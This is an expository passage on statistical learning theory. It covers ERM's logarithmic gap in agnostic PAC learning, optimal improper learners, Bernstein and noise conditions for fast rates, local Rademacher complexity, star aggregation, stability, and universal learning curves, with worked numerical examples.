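The two bounds differ by two logarithms. The one in the first term, ln(1/L*), comes from the number of distinct classifiers that ERM has to tell apart. A classifier with risk near L* disagrees with h* on at most about 2L* of the inputs. Chaining therefore starts at that scale, where a class may already need around (1/L*)ᵈ representatives, a number whose logarithm is d ln(1/L*). In the first term, ERM loses a factor of at most √ln(1/L*), which is a constant when L* is near one half and rises to 1.5 for L* = 0.1, 2.1 for 0.01 and 2.6 for 0.001.

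### Why proper learners lose a logarithmic factor

A better analysis of ERM cannot remove this factor for every class. Hanneke and colleagues prove this with a problem in which every label is "yes", and the learner may even know this. The problem has about d/L* points, and H contains every hypothesis that answers "no" on exactly d of them and "yes" on the rest, so each hypothesis errs only on its d "no" points. The distribution makes d of the points slightly rarer than the others, and the best hypothesis answers "no" on those. A proper learner has to find the rare points by counting how often each point appears in the sample. Its best strategy, which ERM follows, is to pick the d points that appear least often.

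Suppose there are 1,000 points, d is 10 and n is 100,000. An ordinary point appears about 100 times, with a standard deviation of 10. Let ten rare points be 20% less likely, so that each appears about 80 times. Comparing the counts of one rare point and one ordinary point would identify the rare one about 93% of the time. But about seven of the 990 ordinary points will appear 76 times or fewer by chance, along with three or four of the rare ones. ERM picks the ten points with the lowest counts, so most of its picks are ordinary. The best hypothesis has a risk of 0.008, and ERM's is about 0.0093.

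Among u ordinary points, the d with the lowest counts fall below their expected count by roughly √ln(u/d) standard deviations. The rare points can have expected counts that are lower by a similar amount without the learner being able to identify them. Since u/d is about 1/L*, the excess risk is of order √(L* d ln(1/L*)/n). For every proper learner, the theorem gives a distribution of this type that produces an excess risk of that order with probability at least 1/16, provided L* is below a constant and above a multiple of d ln(n/d)/n.

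An improper learner could answer "yes" everywhere and have zero risk. The labels contain no noise, so the difficulty comes entirely from misspecification and from the requirement to output a member of H. The theorem also concerns one specially built class for each d and L*. A lemma by Mathiasen and colleagues shows that ERM over threshold rules, for example, does not incur the factor.

### Pairs of classifiers that disagree

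Hanneke and colleagues also give an improper learner that avoids the loss for most values of L*. Its main idea is that when two good classifiers often disagree, the examples they disagree on are the hard part of the problem. Suppose two filters each have a risk of 0.10 and disagree on 4% of messages. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those messages, which accounts for 0.04 of their combined risk of 0.20. The other 0.16 comes from messages that both get wrong, so both are wrong with probability 0.08. On the 96% of messages where they agree, their error rate is therefore 0.08/0.96, or about 0.083, which is lower than their overall risk of 0.10.

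The algorithm looks for two near-best classifiers that disagree on at least about L*/ln(1/L*) of the inputs. It sets aside the inputs on which they disagree and repeats the search on the rest with fresh examples. Each round reduces the best error rate on the remaining inputs by a fraction of order 1/ln(1/L*). After about ln(1/L*) · ln ln(1/L*) rounds, that rate falls to L*/ln(1/L*), which is low enough to cancel the logarithm in ERM's bound. If a search finds no such pair before then, the near-best classifiers all nearly agree. Their losses then differ on few inputs, so the differences have little variance and ERM can rank the classifiers without the extra logarithmic factor.

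The inputs set aside have a total probability of at most 8L*. The algorithm runs ERM on them separately, using on the order of nL* examples, so the classical bound gives an excess error rate of order √(d/(nL*)) on these inputs. Weighted by their probability, this adds only order √(L*d/n) to the overall risk. To classify a new input, the learner checks whether any of its pairs disagree on it and then uses the classifier trained for that part of the problem.

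This was the first learner proved to have a better agnostic guarantee than ERM. The guarantee matches the lower bound except for a factor of ln⁵(n/d) in the 1/n term. That factor matters little as n goes to infinity, but for d = 1 and n = 10,000 it is about 66,000. The learner also requires δ to be set in advance. Its running time is also an open problem, because nobody knows how to find a disagreeing pair efficiently, even for classes where ERM is fast.

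*On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime* (Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas, 2025) addresses the gap when L* is small. According to Devale and colleagues, its learner has a risk of at most cL* plus a term of the optimal 1/n order, for a constant c of at most 2.1. This bound is optimal when L* is no larger than about (d + ln(1/δ))/n. But with L* = 0.1, a factor of 2.1 would allow a risk of 0.21 however large the sample.

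### Predicting one hidden label

In August 2026, Mathiasen and colleagues closed the gap for all values of L*. Their method builds on a prediction rule that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1988 for the realizable case. The rule takes n inputs and all but one of their labels, and predicts the missing label. Its leave-one-out error is the fraction of labels it predicts wrongly when each is hidden in turn. If the examples are independent draws, the example with the hidden label is equivalent to a new one, so the expected leave-one-out error equals the expected risk after training on n − 1 examples. One can therefore analyse the rule on a fixed sample, without probability.

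The 2ⁿ possible labellings of a sample of n points correspond to the corners of an n-dimensional cube. Hiding one label leaves two candidate labellings, joined by an edge, and a prediction chooses one end of that edge. A complete rule therefore puts an arrow on every edge, pointing to the end it predicts. If the true labelling is the corner v and each label is hidden in turn, the rule makes one mistake for each arrow leading away from v.

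Let k be the number of training errors that the best hypothesis makes on the labelling v. Equivalently, k is the number of edges on the shortest path from v to a labelling that H can produce. The aim is to place the arrows so that every corner has only slightly more than k outgoing ones. If H can produce a single labelling, we can point every arrow towards it, and each corner then has exactly k outgoing arrows. If H can produce every labelling, k is zero everywhere, but the cube has n/2 edges per corner, so some corners must have at least n/2 outgoing arrows. A class of VC dimension d lies between these cases. Mathiasen and colleagues prove that some placement gives every corner at most

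k + 120√(dk) + 7202d

outgoing arrows. The coefficient of 1 on k is essential. An earlier placement by Long allowed about 15(k + d), which exceeds n as soon as the best hypothesis errs on one fifteenth of the sample.

The proof doesn't construct the arrows directly. It uses a form of Hall's theorem, which guarantees a suitable placement if no set of corners contains more internal edges than the total number of outgoing arrows allowed at its corners. What remains is to count edges, and for this the proof uses ERM on random halves of the sample:

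1. Put each of the n positions into a random half with probability 1/2, and find the hypothesis that best fits the labels there.
2. Use that hypothesis to predict the labels outside the half.
3. Consider an edge whose hidden label lies outside the half. Its two ends have the same labels inside the half, so they lead to the same hypothesis, and the prediction is wrong at exactly one end.
4. Average over all random halves. This divides each edge between its two ends, in shares that add up to 1.

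For a corner v and any set of m edges at v, the shares belonging to v add up to at most k + 60√(dm). The second term bounds a Rademacher complexity restricted to those m positions. With m = n, this would give only the familiar √(d/n) rate. But only edges inside the chosen set of corners count, and each has both ends there. Half the average number of internal edges per corner is therefore at most the average of k + 60√(dm), so m cannot be much larger than k + d on average. Replacing m by a multiple of k + d turns √(dm) into √(dk) plus a multiple of d, as the theorem requires.

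### From an average to a high-probability guarantee

The leave-one-out bound controls the expected risk, which isn't enough for a good dependence on δ, because some rules of this kind have a risk that is optimal on average but heavy-tailed across samples. Mathiasen and colleagues therefore average many versions of the rule. They split the sample into three blocks of about k examples each, where k now stands for n/3. They train the rule on the first k examples, then on the first k + 1, and so on up to 2k − 1, and average the resulting predictions for each new input. Each example in the second block is a fresh test of the version trained on the examples before it. These tests depend on one another, but a version of Bernstein's inequality for sequences shows that their average is still unlikely to be misleading.

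The averaged prediction is a score between −1 and +1, which the learner must turn into a "yes" or "no". A majority vote can double the risk, which is harmless when L* is zero but could add 0.1 when L* = 0.1. The learner instead chooses the cut-off that makes the fewest errors on the third block. A cut-off picked uniformly at random between −1 and +1 would have the same expected risk as a random prediction with the same average score, so at least one cut-off is no worse than that random prediction. Choosing among cut-offs is ERM over threshold rules, so it adds no logarithm to the bound.

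The resulting classifier satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L(ĥ) − L* ≤ 2·10⁸ [ √(L*(d + ln(48/δ)) / n) + (d + ln(48/δ)) / n ]

Apart from the constants, this is the lower bound for all learners. The learner needs to know neither L* nor δ.

Three papers from November 2026 extend this work. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) adapts the averaging step to hypotheses that are undefined on some inputs, such as points close to a boundary. ERM can fail for such classes, but Zou's learner needs only the usual order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples for an excess risk of ε. *A Minimax Optimal Leave One Out Bound for Bounded Losses* (Gao and Qian, 2026) extends the leave-one-out bound to M predictors with real-valued outputs, with ln M in place of d. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David,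 Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies misspecification without label noise. If any two hypotheses differ on at most K inputs, a learner that combines ERM with memorised labels needs about K^(1/3)/ε examples, for fixed d and δ and up to logarithmic factors. Without such a limit, as with thresholds on the line, the number of examples still grows as 1/ε² despite the absence of label noise.

### An optimal rate with an unusable constant

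The August 2026 theorem settles how the best achievable excess risk scales with L*, d, n and δ, but its numerical bound is too loose to be useful. With d = 1, L* = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound on excess risk must fall below 0.4 before the guaranteed risk is better than random guessing, which takes about 2·10¹⁷ examples. The VC bound for ERM has a worse rate for small L*, but it reaches 0.4 at about 250 examples.

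The constant grows at each stage of the proof. A factor of 60 from chaining becomes 120 and 7,202 in the leave-one-out bound, 17,000 after the averaging step and 3.1·10⁷ after the choice of a cut-off. It reaches 2·10⁸ when the proof replaces the block size by n. These factors are a poor guide to how the procedures perform. For example, the cut-off step is ERM over threshold rules, and with 10,000 examples, L* = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the lemma in the proof bounds its excess risk by about 1,800. The random-walk calculation for thresholds gave 0.043 for the same procedure and number of examples.

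The new learner's actual excess risk could therefore be close to the lower bound or well above it, and the theorem does not show which at any realistic sample size. So the theorem does not imply that the learner needs 10¹⁷ examples. Nor does it imply that the learner beats ERM in practice, since the factor removed from the main term is 1.5 at L* = 0.1, and only in the worst case. The rule is also hard to compute, because as defined it requires arrows on a cube with 2ⁿ corners, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 examples.

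The proven guarantees for ERM are likely to remain smaller than the new guarantee at any measurable error rate. Even if the constant C in ERM's bound were 1,000, √ln(1/L*) would have to exceed roughly 200,000 before the main term of the new guarantee became smaller. The Bernstein calculation is the better tool for planning a data set with a finite class and a plausible guess at L*.

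## When low noise or curvature makes the excess risk fall faster

ERM compares classifiers on the same examples, so the errors that two classifiers share cancel out. The Bernstein calculation does not account for this because it treats each classifier's training error as a separate noisy measurement. Suppose the best spam filter has a risk of 0.10, a second filter has a risk of 0.11, and they disagree on 1.25% of messages. On 10,000 training messages, each filter's error count has a standard deviation of about 30. The difference between the two counts comes only from the roughly 125 messages on which the filters disagree. This difference has an expected value of 100 and a standard deviation of 11, so ERM will almost never prefer the second filter. If the filters erred independently, they would disagree on 18.8% of messages, the standard deviation of the difference would be 43, and ERM would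 be far more likely to choose the second filter.

The excess risk can fall faster than 1/√n if every hypothesis with risk close to L* makes nearly the same predictions as the best hypothesis, h*. Assumptions about label noise can ensure this, and so can the curvature of the loss function.

### Searching only near the best hypothesis

A bound based on the largest gap over H accounts for hypotheses that ERM would almost never choose. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher complexities*, give this as the reason the ordinary Rademacher complexity cannot yield a rate better than 1/√n. Localisation avoids this problem by studying only the hypotheses near h*.

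*Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization* (Koltchinskii, 2006) describes localisation as a repeated argument. We start with a bound for the whole class, such as 0.046 in the running example. With high probability, ĥ then belongs to the smaller set of hypotheses whose excess risk is at most 0.046. We then apply the same argument to this set alone. If the losses of its members differ little from those of h*, chance distorts the comparison less, and the new bound might be 0.02. This gives a still smaller set containing ĥ, and we repeat the argument until the bound stops improving. Each round adds to the probability of failure, but a few rounds are usually enough.

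To say when the argument gains anything, we need the excess loss of h, which is the difference in loss between h and h* on a single example:

D_h(x, y) = loss of h on (x, y) − loss of h* on (x, y)

The functions D_h for all h in H form the excess-loss class. The expected value of D_h is the excess risk of h. The Bernstein condition, with an exponent β between 0 and 1 and a constant B, requires that for every h in H

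E[D_h²] ≤ B (L(h) − L*)^β

The left-hand side is at least the variance of D_h, so the condition limits that variance too. For classification, D_h² is 1 when h and h* disagree and 0 otherwise, so its expectation is the probability of disagreement. With β = 0 and B = 1, the condition always holds for losses between 0 and 1, so it is no help. With β = 1, a classifier whose excess risk is 0.01 disagrees with h* on at most a fraction 0.01B of inputs.

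### From the condition to the rate

For a finite class, the rate follows from Bernstein's inequality and the union bound. Let Λ now stand for ln(|H|/δ), since only deviations that favour h over h* matter. The excess loss lies between −1 and 1, so with probability at least 1 − δ every h satisfies

L(h) − L* ≤ (average of D_h on the sample) + √(2E[D_h²]Λ/n) + 2Λ/(3n)

For ĥ, the sample average is never positive, because ĥ has a training error no higher than that of h*. Writing ε for the excess risk of ĥ and applying the Bernstein condition gives

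ε ≤ √(2Bε^β Λ/n) + 2Λ/(3n)

The last term is of order 1/n and doesn't affect the rate. If we drop it, square both sides and divide by ε^β, we get

ε ≤ (2BΛ/n)^(1/(2−β))

So the excess risk falls as 1/√n when β = 0, as 1/n when β = 1, and at intermediate rates for β between 0 and 1. The next table gives solutions to the inequality with its last term included, for 1,000 classifiers, δ = 0.05 and B = 1.

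| β | Rate | Bound at n = 10,000 | Bound at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−1/2) | 0.045 | 0.0045 |
| 1/2 | n^(−2/3) | 0.017 | 0.00074 |
| 1 | n^(−1) | 0.0032 | 0.000032 |

These rates can hold even when L* is large, provided that near-best hypotheses agree with h*, whereas the first-order bounds give a gain only when L* is small.

### The fixed point of the local complexity

For infinite classes, a local Rademacher complexity replaces the union bound. It measures how well the excess-loss functions with E[D_h²] of at most r can match random signs. Let ψ(r) be B times this complexity, averaged over samples. As r shrinks, fewer functions qualify and ψ(r) falls. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson add every scaled-down copy αD_h, with α between 0 and 1, which enlarges the class only moderately. For the enlarged class, ψ(r)/√r is non-increasing, so the equation ψ(r) = r has exactly one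 positive solution, r*.

This crossing point determines the excess risk. Take β = 1 and a hypothesis h with E[D_h²] = r. By the Bernstein condition, its excess risk is at least r/B, while sampling error can lower its empirical risk relative to that of h* by only about ψ(r)/B, up to a constant factor. When r is well above r*, ψ(r) is much smaller than r, so h still has higher empirical risk than h*. ERM therefore selects a hypothesis whose r is of order r* or less.

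Suppose ψ(r) = √(rd/n), which is roughly its form for simple classes. The fixed point r* is then d/n. With d = 1 and n = 10,000, repeating the argument from r = 1 gives 0.01, 0.001, about 0.0003 and about 0.0002, approaching 0.0001. The first step gives the familiar √(d/n), and later steps bring the bound closer to d/n. For classes of VC dimension d, r* has an extra logarithmic factor and is of order d ln(n/d)/n.

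For ERM with β = 1, the main term in the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues is 704r*/B in the basic version and 6r*/B when ψ also covers the scaled-down copies. They say they have no reason to think the large constants are optimal.

### Massart's and Tsybakov's noise assumptions

In classification, the Bernstein condition is usually justified through the label noise. Let η(x) be the probability of the label "yes" given x. If h disagrees with the Bayes classifier at x, its error probability there exceeds the Bayes classifier's by |2η(x) − 1|. This difference is 0.8 when η(x) is 0.9, but only 0.02 when η(x) is 0.51.

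Massart's assumption is that η(x) always differs from 1/2 by at least some margin m. If a classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier on a fraction p of inputs, its risk is then at least 2mp higher. If h* is the Bayes classifier, this gives p ≤ (L(h) − L*)/(2m), which is the Bernstein condition with β = 1 and B = 1/(2m).

Tsybakov's assumption is weaker because it allows η(x) to come arbitrarily close to 1/2, but only rarely. For constants c and κ and every t above zero, the probability that η(x) is within t of 1/2 must be at most ct^κ. Again let h disagree with the Bayes classifier on a fraction p of inputs. At most ct^κ of these lie in the ambiguous zone, and on the others the penalty is at least 2t. The excess risk is therefore at least 2t(p − ct^κ). Choosing t so that ct^κ = p/2 makes this tp, and solving for p gives

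p ≤ (2c)^(1/(1+κ)) (L(h) − L*)^(κ/(1+κ))

So β = κ/(1 + κ), as Bartlett, Mendelson and Philips (2010) also state in *On the Optimality of Sample-Based Estimates*. For both assumptions, they spell out the premise that the class contains the Bayes classifier.

In a simple case, x is uniform between 0 and 1 and η(x) = x. The best rule is a threshold at 0.5, with a risk of 0.25. The chance that x is within t of 0.5 is 2t, so κ = 1, β = 1/2 and the rate is n^(−2/3). A threshold at 0.6 disagrees with the best one on 10% of inputs. The labels on those inputs are nearly coin flips, so the mistake is hard to detect but adds only 0.01 to the risk.

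### The running example with flipped labels

Suppose one of the 1,000 classifiers is the true rule, and a faulty recorder flips each label with probability 0.1. Then η(x) is always 0.1 or 0.9, so m = 0.4, β = 1 and B = 1.25. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the inequality for ε gives an excess risk of at most 0.0037. The classical bound was 0.046, and the first-order bound with exact variances was 0.030.

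The value is also below 0.01, the lowest that a bound covering every distribution can go. That floor came from classifiers whose errors are independent. When labels are flipped and the true rule is in H, a classifier with risk 0.11 must disagree with the best one on exactly 1.25% of inputs, as in the opening example, so their errors cannot be independent.

The bound depends heavily on the flip rate. At 40%, B is 5 and the bound is 0.011. At 49%, B is 50 and the bound is 0.10, which is worse than the classical value. With that much noise, the 1/n bound becomes smaller than the classical one only at about 50,000 examples.

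The general theorem is much looser than this direct calculation. For a flip rate of 10% and the usual estimate of the complexity of 1,000 functions, the version with constant 704 gives a bound above 1, and the version with constant 6 gives about 0.02. As with chaining, the general method establishes a rate for infinite classes, but its constants are too large to give tight numerical bounds.

### When H lacks the Bayes classifier

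The noise conditions compare each classifier with the Bayes classifier, whereas ERM's excess risk is measured against h*, the best classifier in H. Mehta and Williamson (2014), in *From Stochastic Mixability to Fast Rates*, credit Guillaume Lecué with pinpointing this difference between the noise conditions and the Bernstein condition. If h* is not the Bayes classifier, the derivation fails, however little label noise there is.

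Suppose all messages are spam and no label is ever wrong. H contains only two filters. Filter 1 misses only one type of message, which makes up 10% of the mail, and filter 2 misses only a different type, which makes up 10.5%. The two filters therefore disagree on 20.5% of messages. Massart's assumption holds with the largest possible margin, m = 1/2, so the flawed argument would give B = 1. Since filter 2 has an excess risk of 0.005, the filters could then disagree on at most 0.5% of messages.

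ERM chooses a filter by counting which type of message is rarer in the sample. This is the same problem as with the coin, except that the randomness is in the inputs instead of the labels. On 10,000 messages the expected difference between the counts is 50 and its standard deviation is 45, so ERM chooses filter 2 about 13% of the time. The formula with B = 1 would have limited the excess risk to about 0.001 with 95% probability.

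The same problem arises with the 1,000 classifiers that give the floor of 0.01, because no classifier in H comes close to the Bayes risk. They err independently and only about a tenth of the time, so a majority vote over them would hardly ever be wrong, and the Bayes risk is therefore almost zero.

Misspecification doesn't always cause this problem. In the earlier example where the answer is "yes" between 0.3 and 0.9, the best threshold is at 0.3 and no threshold is the Bayes classifier. But every other threshold disagrees with the best one with probability at most 1.4 times its own excess risk, so the Bernstein condition holds with β = 1 and B = 1.4. The problem arises when H contains hypotheses that are almost as good as h* but quite different from it. Koltchinskii's bound similarly loosens when several hypotheses tie for the lowest risk, because the set of near-best hypotheses then doesn't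 shrink towards a single point.

### Squared loss and convex classes

With squared loss, assuming that H is convex can replace assumptions about noise. A class of real-valued predictors is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Linear functions form a convex class, with or without a limit on the length of the weight vector.

Take any h in a convex class and write Y for the true value. Moving from h* a short way towards h gives another member of the class, which cannot have a lower risk than h*. This means that E[(h* − Y)(h − h*)] is at least zero. Expanding the square then gives

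L(h) − L* = E[(h − h*)²] + 2E[(h* − Y)(h − h*)] ≥ E[(h − h*)²]

A predictor with a small excess risk must therefore be close to h*. If prediction errors are at most 1 in size, the excess loss is at most 2|h − h*|, so E[D_h²] ≤ 4(L(h) − L*). The Bernstein condition then holds with β = 1 and B = 4 for every distribution that satisfies this bound on the errors. The argument does not require H to contain the best possible predictor. Mehta and Williamson trace fast rates for agnostic learning over convex classes to a 1998 paper by Lee, Bartlett and Williamson.

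The fast rate can disappear if H is not convex. Let Y be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let H contain only the constant predictions 0 and 1. The squared loss is then 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so this is the coin problem again. With 10,000 flips and the worst bias, the expected excess risk of ERM is 0.0017. If H instead contains all constants between 0 and 1, ERM outputs the observed fraction of heads, and its expected excess risk is 0.000025. The larger class has the faster rate because it also contains the predictions between the two extremes. Its L* is also lower, about 0.25 instead of 0.5.

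The same difficulty arises for squared loss with noiseless observations of a target function, as Lecué and Mendelson (2010) show in *Sharper lower bounds on the performance of the empirical risk minimization algorithm*. Suppose several members of H tie for the lowest risk. For every large enough n, we can shift the target slightly so that a single member becomes best, yet ERM's excess risk is at least of order 1/√n with a probability that does not shrink as n grows. The harmful shift gets smaller as n increases, like the worst bias of the coin. Their lower bound is also larger when the set of tied functions is richer.

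### Audibert's star algorithm

An improper learner can avoid the slow rate by averaging predictors in H, even when the average is not in H. The midpoint of two predictors improves on their average mean squared error by a quarter of their mean squared difference. For example, if two forecasts each have a mean squared error of 0.10 and their mean squared difference is 0.04, their midpoint has a mean squared error of 0.09. Averaging therefore helps most when good predictors are far apart, which is the hard case for ERM.

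Jean-Yves Audibert's star algorithm uses this gain in two steps:

1. Run ERM over H to obtain a first predictor ĝ.
2. Run ERM again over all line segments that join ĝ to a member of H, so that each candidate is a weighted average of ĝ and one other predictor.

The segments form a star around ĝ. For a convex class they add no new functions, so the algorithm is ordinary ERM. In the example with the constants 0 and 1, the single segment contains every constant in between, so the algorithm outputs the observed fraction of heads.

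Audibert introduced the method for finite classes, and Liang, Rakhlin and Sridharan (2015), in *Learning with Square Loss*, analyse it for arbitrary ones. They prove that its output f̂ satisfies, for every h in H,

L̂(h) − L̂(f̂) ≥ c × (average of (f̂ − h)² on the sample)

with c = 1/18 in general and c = 1 for convex classes. Plain ERM over a non-convex class guarantees only that the left-hand side, with ĥ in place of f̂, is at least zero. The inequality means that if f̂ is far from h*, it must also fit the training data much better than h* does, and a difference that large is unlikely to be luck.

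The corresponding measure of class size is the offset Rademacher complexity, the average over random signs of

max over g of (1/n) Σ [σᵢ g(xᵢ) − C g(xᵢ)²]

where g ranges over differences between predictors and C is a positive constant. The squared term penalises distant functions, so localisation happens without a separate search for a fixed point. For N functions this complexity is at most ln N/(2Cn). To see this, multiply the sum for one function by 2C and take the exponential. The average of the result over random signs is at most 1, because the squared term exactly offsets the usual bound on the random part. Summing over the N functions and taking a logarithm gives the result, with n where the ordinary complexity has √n.

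Again, this result establishes the rate more precisely than the size of the excess risk. With predictions and errors of at most 1, the constants in Liang and colleagues' bound on expected excess risk multiply (ln N)/n by about 900, before accounting for the added segments. For N = 1,000 predictors and n = 10,000 examples, this product is already about 0.6.

*Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition* (2022) gives guarantees for the star algorithm whose failure probability falls exponentially. *Localization, Convexity, and Star Aggregation* (Vijaykumar, 2021) extends the algorithm from squared loss to a broader family of curved losses and obtains fast rates for improper versions of logistic regression. The 0-or-1 loss has no curvature to exploit, and the √(d/n) lower bound for classification also applies to improper learners.

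### Heavy-tailed data

The local Rademacher theorems assume that predictions and outcomes are bounded. Mendelson (2014) points out in *Learning without Concentration* that this assumption excludes even linear regression with Gaussian noise. With heavier tails, where very large values are rare but not negligible, sample averages can be far from their expectations too often for the standard proofs to work.

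Mendelson's alternative starts by splitting the excess squared loss on the sample into two averages:

average of (h − h*)² + 2 × average of (h* − Y)(h − h*)

ERM can choose h only if the sum is at most zero, so h is ruled out if the first average is not too small and the second is not too negative. The first average therefore needs only a lower bound, and an occasional huge value can only raise it. Suppose a quantity has absolute value 20 with probability 1/10,000 and is otherwise 1 or −1. Its expected square is about 1.04. About 1% of samples of 100 contain a value of size 20, which raises the average square to at least 4.99. An upper bound near the expectation therefore fails about 1% of the time, but the average square is never below 1.

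The small-ball condition requires that, for some positive constants u and q, the difference |h − h*| is at least u times its root-mean-square value with probability at least q. This prevents h and h* from differing only on extremely rare inputs. Except with exponentially small probability, at least about qn/2 of the n examples then have a difference this large, so the average of (h − h*)² over the sample is at least qu²/2 times its expectation. For convex classes, Mendelson extends this lower bound to all hypotheses that are not too close to h* and derives bounds on ERM's distance from h*.

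These bounds also improve on the older theory for bounded data, because they depend on the actual noise. Suppose that y is a linear function of k random signs plus noise of size σ, and that the coefficients' absolute values sum to at most R. For large n, the older theorem bounds the squared distance by a quantity of order R²k/n, even when there is almost no noise. The correct order is σ²k/n. With R = 10 and σ = 0.1, the older bound is too large by a factor of about 10,000, ignoring constants.

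According to *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments* (2016), ERM with squared loss still cannot combine high accuracy with high confidence when tails are heavy, because outliers have too much influence. *Learning without concentration for general loss functions* (Mendelson, 2017) shows that a suitable loss can remove much of the harm from noisy outcomes. One example is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, with the changeover matched to the noise level. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (Grünwald and Mehta, 2016) recovers the rate n^(−1/(2−β)), up to logarithms, for unbounded losses under different conditions. One condition is that when a predictor is worse than the best one, the sample has a reasonable chance of revealing it.

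### Stable learning rules

Fast rates can also be proved without using the size of H. A learning rule is uniformly stable with parameter γ if replacing one training example changes its loss on any new example by at most γ. Let ERM choose a parameter vector w. Suppose the loss changes by at most G per unit of distance in w and is λ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as sharply as λ/2 times squared distance. Replacing one of the n examples then moves ERM's choice by at most 2G/(λn), so γ is at most 2G²/(λn), whatever the number of parameters.

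The same curvature implies a Bernstein condition. A parameter vector at distance s from the best one has an excess risk of at least λs²/2, and its loss on any example differs from the best vector's loss by at most Gs. The condition therefore holds with β = 1 and B = 2G²/λ.

In 2009 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used stability to prove that the expected excess risk is of order G²/(λn). Turning this average into a guarantee with confidence 1 − δ was harder. Markov's inequality multiplies the bound by 1/δ, or 1,000 when δ = 0.001. In 2021 Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy reduced the factor to the order of ln n · ln(1/δ), which is 64 for the same δ and 10,000 examples. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, then removed ln n and proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most of order

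G² ln(1/δ) / (λn)

The remaining factor is 6.9 in this example, apart from a universal constant.

Their proof separates ordinary sampling error from the error caused by using the same sample to select the rule's output. The Bernstein condition makes the sampling error shrink along with the excess risk, and stability limits the other error. Earlier proofs added up the effects of blocks of examples that doubled in size, which introduced the logarithm, while the new proof treats all pairs of examples together. The result also covers stable rules under a more general Bernstein condition that allows several best solutions.

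### The constants that nobody observes

Calculating a fast-rate bound for classification requires values for β and B, which both depend on the unknown distribution. A training error near 0.10 doesn't determine them. The class could contain the true rule and the labels could be flipped 10% of the time, in which case the running example's bound of 0.0037 is valid. The same error could also come from exact labels and a class of very different, imperfect classifiers, for which the excess risk may reach 0.01. *Local Rademacher complexities* also contains versions in which the fixed point is estimated from the sample, but the analyst still has to supply B.

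Curvature is easier to establish. For squared loss over a convex class, B = 4 follows from a known limit on the errors. For strongly convex losses, G and λ often follow from the range of the data and the analyst's choice of penalty on large weights, although the guarantee then concerns the penalised risk. Neither result directly limits the excess number of classification errors. An analyst who plans a data set for classification using 1/n instead of 1/√n relies on an assumption about how other classifiers behave relative to the best one, and if that assumption is wrong, the planned sample may be far too small.

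## Learning curves for one fixed distribution

The developer of a spam filter usually has one source of mail and collects more of it over time. The 1/√n lower bound instead uses a different coin, and so a different distribution, at each sample size. For one fixed distribution, the learning curve (the graph of excess risk against n) can eventually fall much faster than 1/√n.

### Two classifiers with a fixed difference in risk

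Let H contain two classifiers with risks L* and L* + Δ. ERM can choose the worse one only if it makes no more training errors than the better one. On each example, the loss of the worse classifier minus the loss of the better one is −1, 0 or 1, with expected value Δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n such differences is zero or less with probability at most exp(−nΔ²/2). A wrong choice adds Δ to the risk, so ERM's expected excess risk is at most

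Δ exp(−nΔ²/2)

The table gives the value of this bound. Each row except the last is the curve for one fixed Δ.

| Δ | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.061 | 0.00067 | 2·10⁻²³ | 7·10⁻²¹⁹ |
| 0.03 | 0.029 | 0.019 | 0.00033 | 9·10⁻²² |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0095 | 0.0061 | 0.000067 |
| 0.003 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0029 | 0.0019 |
| Largest for any Δ | 0.061 | 0.019 | 0.0061 | 0.0019 |

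For a fixed Δ, the bound stays nearly flat until n approaches 1/Δ² and then falls exponentially. The last row falls only as 0.61/√n because it uses the worst Δ for each sample size, which is 1/√n. At n = 10,000, the worst Δ is 0.01. The bound for Δ = 0.1 is about 10²⁰ times smaller at that sample size, but a guarantee for all distributions must also cover Δ = 0.01.

The same argument works for any finite class. Hanneke and Moran (2026) show in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* that ERM fails to pick a best hypothesis with probability at most 2|H|exp(−nΔ²/2), where Δ is now the smallest difference in risk between a best hypothesis and any hypothesis that is not best. For 1,000 classifiers, 10,000 examples and Δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.0075. If Δ = 0.01, the bound exceeds 1 until n reaches about 152,000, but falls to about 0.0006 by n = 300,000.

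### Uniform and universal rates

A uniform rate holds with the same constants for every distribution. A universal rate also covers every distribution, but its constants may depend on the distribution. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, define it for realizable problems, and the agnostic version replaces risk with excess risk. A class is learnable at universal rate R if a single learner satisfies, for every distribution and every n,

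expected excess risk ≤ C R(cn)

where C and c are positive and may depend on the distribution but not on n. For the two classifiers, R(n) = exp(−n), C = Δ and c = Δ²/2. No positive c works for every Δ, so the uniform rate for the same pair is only 1/√n.

Bousquet and colleagues argue that universal rates correspond to what practitioners measure. Practitioners draw a learning curve by training on larger and larger samples from one distribution and testing each trained model on fresh data. To observe the uniform rate, they would have to repeat this for many distributions and keep only the highest error at each sample size.

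"A Theory of Universal Learning" proves that, in the realizable case, every class of at least three classifiers has one of three best universal rates: exp(−n), 1/n or arbitrarily slow. Finite classes have the exponential rate, and thresholds on the real line have the rate 1/n. "Arbitrarily slow" means that for any learner and any sequence tending to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution for which the expected risk exceeds that sequence at infinitely many sample sizes.

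### Cohn and Tesauro's experiments

In 1990, Cohn and Tesauro had already found both exponential and 1/n learning curves when they trained small neural networks on four artificial tasks in *Can neural networks do better than the Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds?* In the majority task, the answer is "yes" if more than half of the binary inputs are 1. The threshold task is the continuous counterpart, where inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the answer is "yes" if their sum exceeds half the number of inputs. The two XOR tasks each add one binary input to one of these tasks, and the answer is "yes" if this input disagrees with the majority or threshold answer for the others.

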